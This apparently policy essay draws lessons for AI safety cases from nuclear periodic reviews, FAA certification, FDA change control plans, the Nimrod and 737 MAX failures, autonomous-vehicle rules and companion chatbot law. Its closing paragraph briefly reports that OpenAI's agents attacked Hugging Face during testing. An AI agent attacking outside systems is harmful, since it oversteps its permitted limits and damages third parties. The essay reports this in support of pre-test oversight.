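Operators also review each modification and incident as it comes up. The ten-year review is for problems that those smaller reviews miss, such as 50 harmless modifications that together make the plant less safe or its safety documents unusable. Another reason not to wait longer than ten years, according to the draft guide, is that the people who remember the last review will have left.

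Ten years is about a quarter of a 40-year reactor's life, which is equivalent to three months for an AI model that stays on sale for a year. This rough comparison suggests that the hospital assistant's six-month expiry date is fairly relaxed by nuclear standards. The guide also accepts that some countries prefer continuous assessment to a big periodic review, as long as it achieves the same ends. The United States uses continuous assessment, which probably suits software better.

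### A billion flying hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new type of airliner before an airline can fly it. Its rules require any failure that would cause a catastrophe to be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean a chance of less than one in a billion per flying hour. No manufacturer could show this by flying, because it would need three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. This figure follows from the rule that 3,000 trials without a failure support a limit of about 1 in 1,000.

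When a failure rate is too low to test, manufacturers argue from the design. Suppose two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours. If nothing can disable both at once, they will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Regulators can accept this figure because engineers understand how sensors fail and can look for anything the two have in common, such as a shared power supply. The argument still depends on someone having noticed that losing both sensors would be catastrophic.

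Once an aircraft is approved, a second set of duties begins, known as continued airworthiness. The manufacturer must tell the FAA about certain serious failures, generally within 24 hours of establishing that one has happened. The FAA can then issue an airworthiness directive, which makes it illegal to fly the aircraft unless the owner carries out an inspection, repair or change of procedure. Airlines keep records for each aircraft, so an inspector can check whether a particular plane has had a particular repair. Most companies that build products on an AI model would struggle to identify which version of the model produced a particular past response.

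### Updates that the regulator approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of the riskiest medical devices to provide reasonable assurance that the devices are safe and effective, usually from clinical trials. Most AI devices take an easier route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. After approval, makers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, generally within 30 days, or within five working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public.

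A significant change normally requires a new submission to the FDA, which is awkward for software that improves with more data. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA clear authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future updates before the maker has built them. For software that looks for strokes on brain scans, it might work like this:

1. The maker describes the changes it wants to make. It will retrain the software on images from two more brands of scanner.
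2. It writes a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update. On 2,000 scans that the software has never seen, the new version must find at least 92% of strokes and raise false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy patients.
3. It assesses the risks of the changes, for instance that the software might get better with the new scanners and worse with the old ones.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.
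5. A year later the maker retrains the software. If the new version passes, hospitals can have it without another submission. If it finds only 90% of strokes, the maker can't release it under the plan, however good the reason sounds.

A version for children would need a new submission because the plan didn't mention children. The FDA has therefore decided in advance which changes count as minor. The law also addresses gradual decline, because a maker that wants to show that a new device is equivalent to this one must compare it with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

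*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum, examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation had more recalls. The high share of early recalls suggests that the review before sale missed faults that ordinary use soon exposed, although a recall can also be a good sign, since careful makers find more faults.

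There is much less data on harm. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 devices to 943 reports of adverse events, nearly all of which involved a handful of products. The other devices may work well, or nobody may have recognised their mistakes. If the stroke software misses a stroke and a doctor misses it too, the hospital will probably record a doctor's error. So even here, where reporting is compulsory and each product does a single task, the regulator may not find out that an AI system has become less accurate.

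### Two chatbots built on one model

Suppose two companies build apps on the same language model. One sells a companion that helps people "unwind after a stressful day". The other sells a depression treatment that doctors prescribe alongside ordinary therapy.

| | Companion | Treatment for depression |
|---|---|---|
| What may the maker claim? | That it helps users relax, manage stress or feel less lonely | That it treats depression, as far as the evidence goes |
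| What must it prove before sale? | Nothing to the FDA, though it needs evidence for any health benefit it advertises | That the app is safe and effective for this use, probably with a clinical trial |
| What must it report? | In California, yearly figures on referrals to crisis services, from July 2027 | Deaths and serious injuries to which the app may have contributed |
| Can it replace the model? | Yes, overnight | Only after a new FDA review, unless an approved plan covers the change |

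Whether American law treats health software as a medical device depends mostly on what its maker claims. Software is not a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. The FDA can look beyond the marketing if a product's design shows that it is for treatment, but a maker can avoid most of the regulatory work by wording its claims carefully.

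Someone who is thinking about suicide may tell a companion app, and its reply matters as much as a prescribed app's would. The companion app may even be more dangerous, because no doctor has assessed its users and no trial has shown what happens to people who talk to it for months.

The gap also affects which products stay on the market. A strict rule that is easy to avoid can reduce the number of tested products without reducing the number of untested ones. Woebot Health, which made one of the best-known therapy chatbots, closed its app in June 2025. Its founder largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, and said that AI was moving faster than the agency. People could still talk about their depression with a general-purpose chatbot whose maker had never applied for approval.

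States have begun to add rules where regulation is light. Since January 2026, California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has required operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to publish details of it. Operators must also remind users they know are children that they are talking to a machine. Injured users can sue, but no official has to approve the procedure first, and an operator can comply even if its procedure works badly.

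### Who decides that a car can drive

European authorities test and approve a type of car before anyone can buy it. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration explains that it sets performance standards, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet them, and it may check afterwards. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), American standards have to be specific and objective. That works for brakes, which can be required to stop a car within a set distance, but it is much harder to set such a standard for noticing that a child is about to run into the road.

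The United Nations' new rules on automated driving use a safety case instead. The maker has to argue, with evidence, that its system poses no unreasonable risk under the conditions it is meant for, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. It also has to run an audited safety management system, show that its simulations are credible, record safety-relevant data in the vehicle, and keep monitoring and reporting after sale. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). But the rules set no numerical pass mark. They require, for example, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", so approval depends a good deal on the judgment of the official who reads the argument.

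The UN rules come in two sets with different legal force. The first is a global technical regulation, which countries including the United States and China voted to establish on June 24, 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Each country decides whether to put it into national law, and Sidley thought in March that the United States "almost certainly will not". The second set is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026) dated July 30 gives those countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

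The US federal government is still deciding how to regulate automated vehicles. On September 3, the US Department of Transportation promised the first federal safety standards for how competently automated vehicles drive, in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. The same week, Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals and which Tesla had certified itself. Condon (2026) reports in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* that federal regulators opened an investigation the day after the launch.

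According to WardsAuto, the investigation will examine the process and data behind Tesla's certification of the Cybercab, including how much Tesla relied on its own decision that certain standards don't apply to a car without manual controls. Tesla could be found right about those standards without any federal official having judged whether the Cybercab drives well.

Self-certification can lead to long disputes, although it is meant to be quick. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox certified its own vehicle, which has no manual controls, in 2022, and the regulator questioned the certification. After a standoff of about two years, Zoox agreed to seek an exemption, which it received only in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). Such exemptions cover up to 2,500 vehicles a year. A clear approval procedure might well have taken less time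 than the four years spent arguing about rules written for cars with drivers.

Congress has considered a compromise. The U.S. Congress' *Safely Ensuring Lives Future Deployment and Research In Vehicle Evolution Act* (2026) was introduced in February. Smart Cities Dive reports that an earlier draft would have required carmakers to write a safety case and send it to the regulator, but would have let them certify it themselves. A subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11, and Congress Docket (2026) showed no further progress by June. Even a self-certified safety case would be better than a certificate alone, because after a crash investigators could compare it with what happened, though it might go unread until then.

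### A safety case that nobody had read

A fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after it refuelled in the air, and killed all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot air duct. The aircraft had a recent safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work on it between 2001 and 2005, a Ministry of Defence team managed and completed it, and another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser.

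Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who investigated the loss of the aircraft, called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that a careful one would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and didn't tell the ministry how many. QinetiQ supported sign-off without having read the reports. These failures stemmed from an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years, which meant people were filling in the argument for a conclusion they already believed.

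This arrangement had an author, a customer and an independent checker, which on paper made it better than what most AI developers have today. It failed because each party could assume that another had done the difficult work. An AI company can make the same mistake with a model that millions of people have used for a year without a disaster.

Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents that concentrated on the main dangers, starting with what could kill people. That instruction matters more than his proposal to rename the documents "risk cases" so that authors would stop setting out to prove that a system was safe. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. They also object to AI researchers reviving the idea as an addition to safety cases, since its inventors meant it as a replacement.

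### The change that Boeing's analysis missed

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor had triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had approved the aircraft but delegated much of the detailed work to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf. Such delegation is normal in aviation because the manufacturer has most of the experts, and airliners approved this way have an excellent safety record.

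Boeing originally designed MCAS to move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. Late in development, it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at lower speeds, without properly revising the safety analysis it had given the FAA. Key FAA staff didn't understand how powerful the software had become. The new version also relied on a single sensor, so Boeing couldn't base a safety argument on two independent sensors. A dynamic safety case is meant to catch this kind of change.

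The House transportation committee's 2020 report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, describes a second failure. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds. In a simulator, one of its own test pilots took more than ten and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing didn't give the FAA that finding. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of airline pilots' manuals.

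The system for continued airworthiness also failed, although it identified the risk. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It had told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Regulators grounded the fleet only after the second crash, which came less than five months after the first. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States.

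The FAA had the power to halt use and a number that arguably justified doing so, but it still waited. An AI company that plans to withdraw a product "if the risk becomes unacceptable" should decide beforehand the number at which it would do so, because after an accident everyone involved will have reasons to hope that a repair is nearly ready.

### Should lightly regulated products have more public records?

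People often conclude, with good reason, that public records matter more where regulation is light, because no authority has checked the product. An airline passenger doesn't need to read the aircraft's certification file, because a regulator with the power to refuse approval has already read it. A person choosing a companion chatbot has no such protection. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI as a whole gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

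A public record that nobody has checked can mislead people. Tesla has told the public that its driver-assistance software is far safer than a human driver. Drawing on a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) alleges in a June letter to the regulator that the statistics behind this claim are misleading and incomplete, and that the regulator's own data have dangerous gaps.

Official crash counts are hard to compare without knowing how many miles each company's cars have driven. According to a count published in Newsday, Tesla had reported 2,308 of the just over 2,600 crashes involving driver-assistance software that carmakers had reported since 2021, but it also makes most of the cars with such software. A company with 100 crashes in 50 million miles has a much better record than one with 20 crashes in 2 million, though the second would look safer from the crash totals alone.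 California's figures on crisis referrals could have the same problem. A companion app that reports 10,000 referrals may have more users than its rivals, a higher proportion of users in crisis, or a better way of noticing them.

Heavily regulated industries still need openness. If Boeing had described MCAS in the pilots' manual, thousands of pilots with a strong interest in the answer could have asked what happened when its sensor failed. Under light regulation, checking falls to outsiders such as researchers, journalists and injured users' lawyers. The record must therefore be detailed enough for them to test, and include the number of conversations, the software version and the method of counting. Publication alone can achieve very little, as New York City's hiring-audit law showed.

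### Do lower stakes justify thinner records?

The second common conclusion is that a low-risk product needs less paperwork, and safety engineers broadly agree. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) states that a safety argument needs more detail the more critical, novel and uncertain the system and its setting are. Reviewing a recipe chatbot as thoroughly as a nuclear reactor would waste time and might lead a small company to give up on a harmless product.

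Only one of those three tests is about the stakes, though. A companion chatbot is also new, and its long-term effects on lonely people are uncertain, so it would need a fuller record than people might expect from its cheerful advertising.

Stakes also depend on how many people use a product. Suppose the companion has 2 million users who each have one conversation a day, and one conversation in a million encourages a vulnerable person to hurt themselves. That is about 730 such conversations a year. If 5,000 patients use the prescribed app just as often, and it fails at the same rate, there will be about two. Even if the rate is ten times higher because the patients are more vulnerable, there will be about 18, so the companion, despite its thin record, would produce about 40 times as many harmful conversations.

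A maker that wants to keep a thin record should therefore have to justify the claim that the stakes are low. One page might be enough for the recipe chatbot. It would describe what the app is for, what people have actually used it for, roughly how many people use it, which model it runs on, and how it responds to a question about food allergies or an eating disorder. If conversations show that many users want advice about a disease, the page no longer justifies a thin record, and the maker has to do more.

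### Where general-purpose AI doesn't fit

A general-purpose model may be used in a hospital, a toy or a bank, whereas an airliner or a reactor has one main purpose. Habli and colleagues distinguish arguments about a dangerous ability in a model from arguments about a particular product in a particular place. Most safety cases for frontier AI are about the model's abilities, while most of the experience in older industries is with particular products. The stroke software can have a plan for future changes because doctors largely agree on what counts as finding a stroke. Nobody could write an equally short list of pass criteria for everything a general-purpose model might do, although the makers of individual products could write one for theirs.

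Older standards also assume much lower failure rates. Traditional machinery standards grade safety functions by how reliable they must be, and the strictest grade allows between 1 failure in 10,000 uses and 1 in 100,000. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) puts the typical error rate of image-recognition and similar models at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. Models have improved since, but even the lowest of those rates was ten times the highest the strictest grade allows. The standards also assume that safety functions are simple, like a light beam that stops a machine when someone reaches in. An AI system that has to work out what a person is about to do doesn't fit that assumption.

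Halting use of an AI model is also harder. When regulators grounded the 737 MAX, they had to stop 387 aircraft, and they knew where each one was. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but if it has published the weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep using the model. For an open-weight model, approval before release therefore has to provide the protection that other industries get from recalls and groundings, and the evidence should be correspondingly stronger.

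Approval before sale may also come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before the models were on sale. Aviation rules partly address this problem by requiring manufacturers to get the FAA's permission even for test flights, and the FAA can restrict where the flights take place and who may be on board. California doesn't require AI developers to get state approval before they begin a test.
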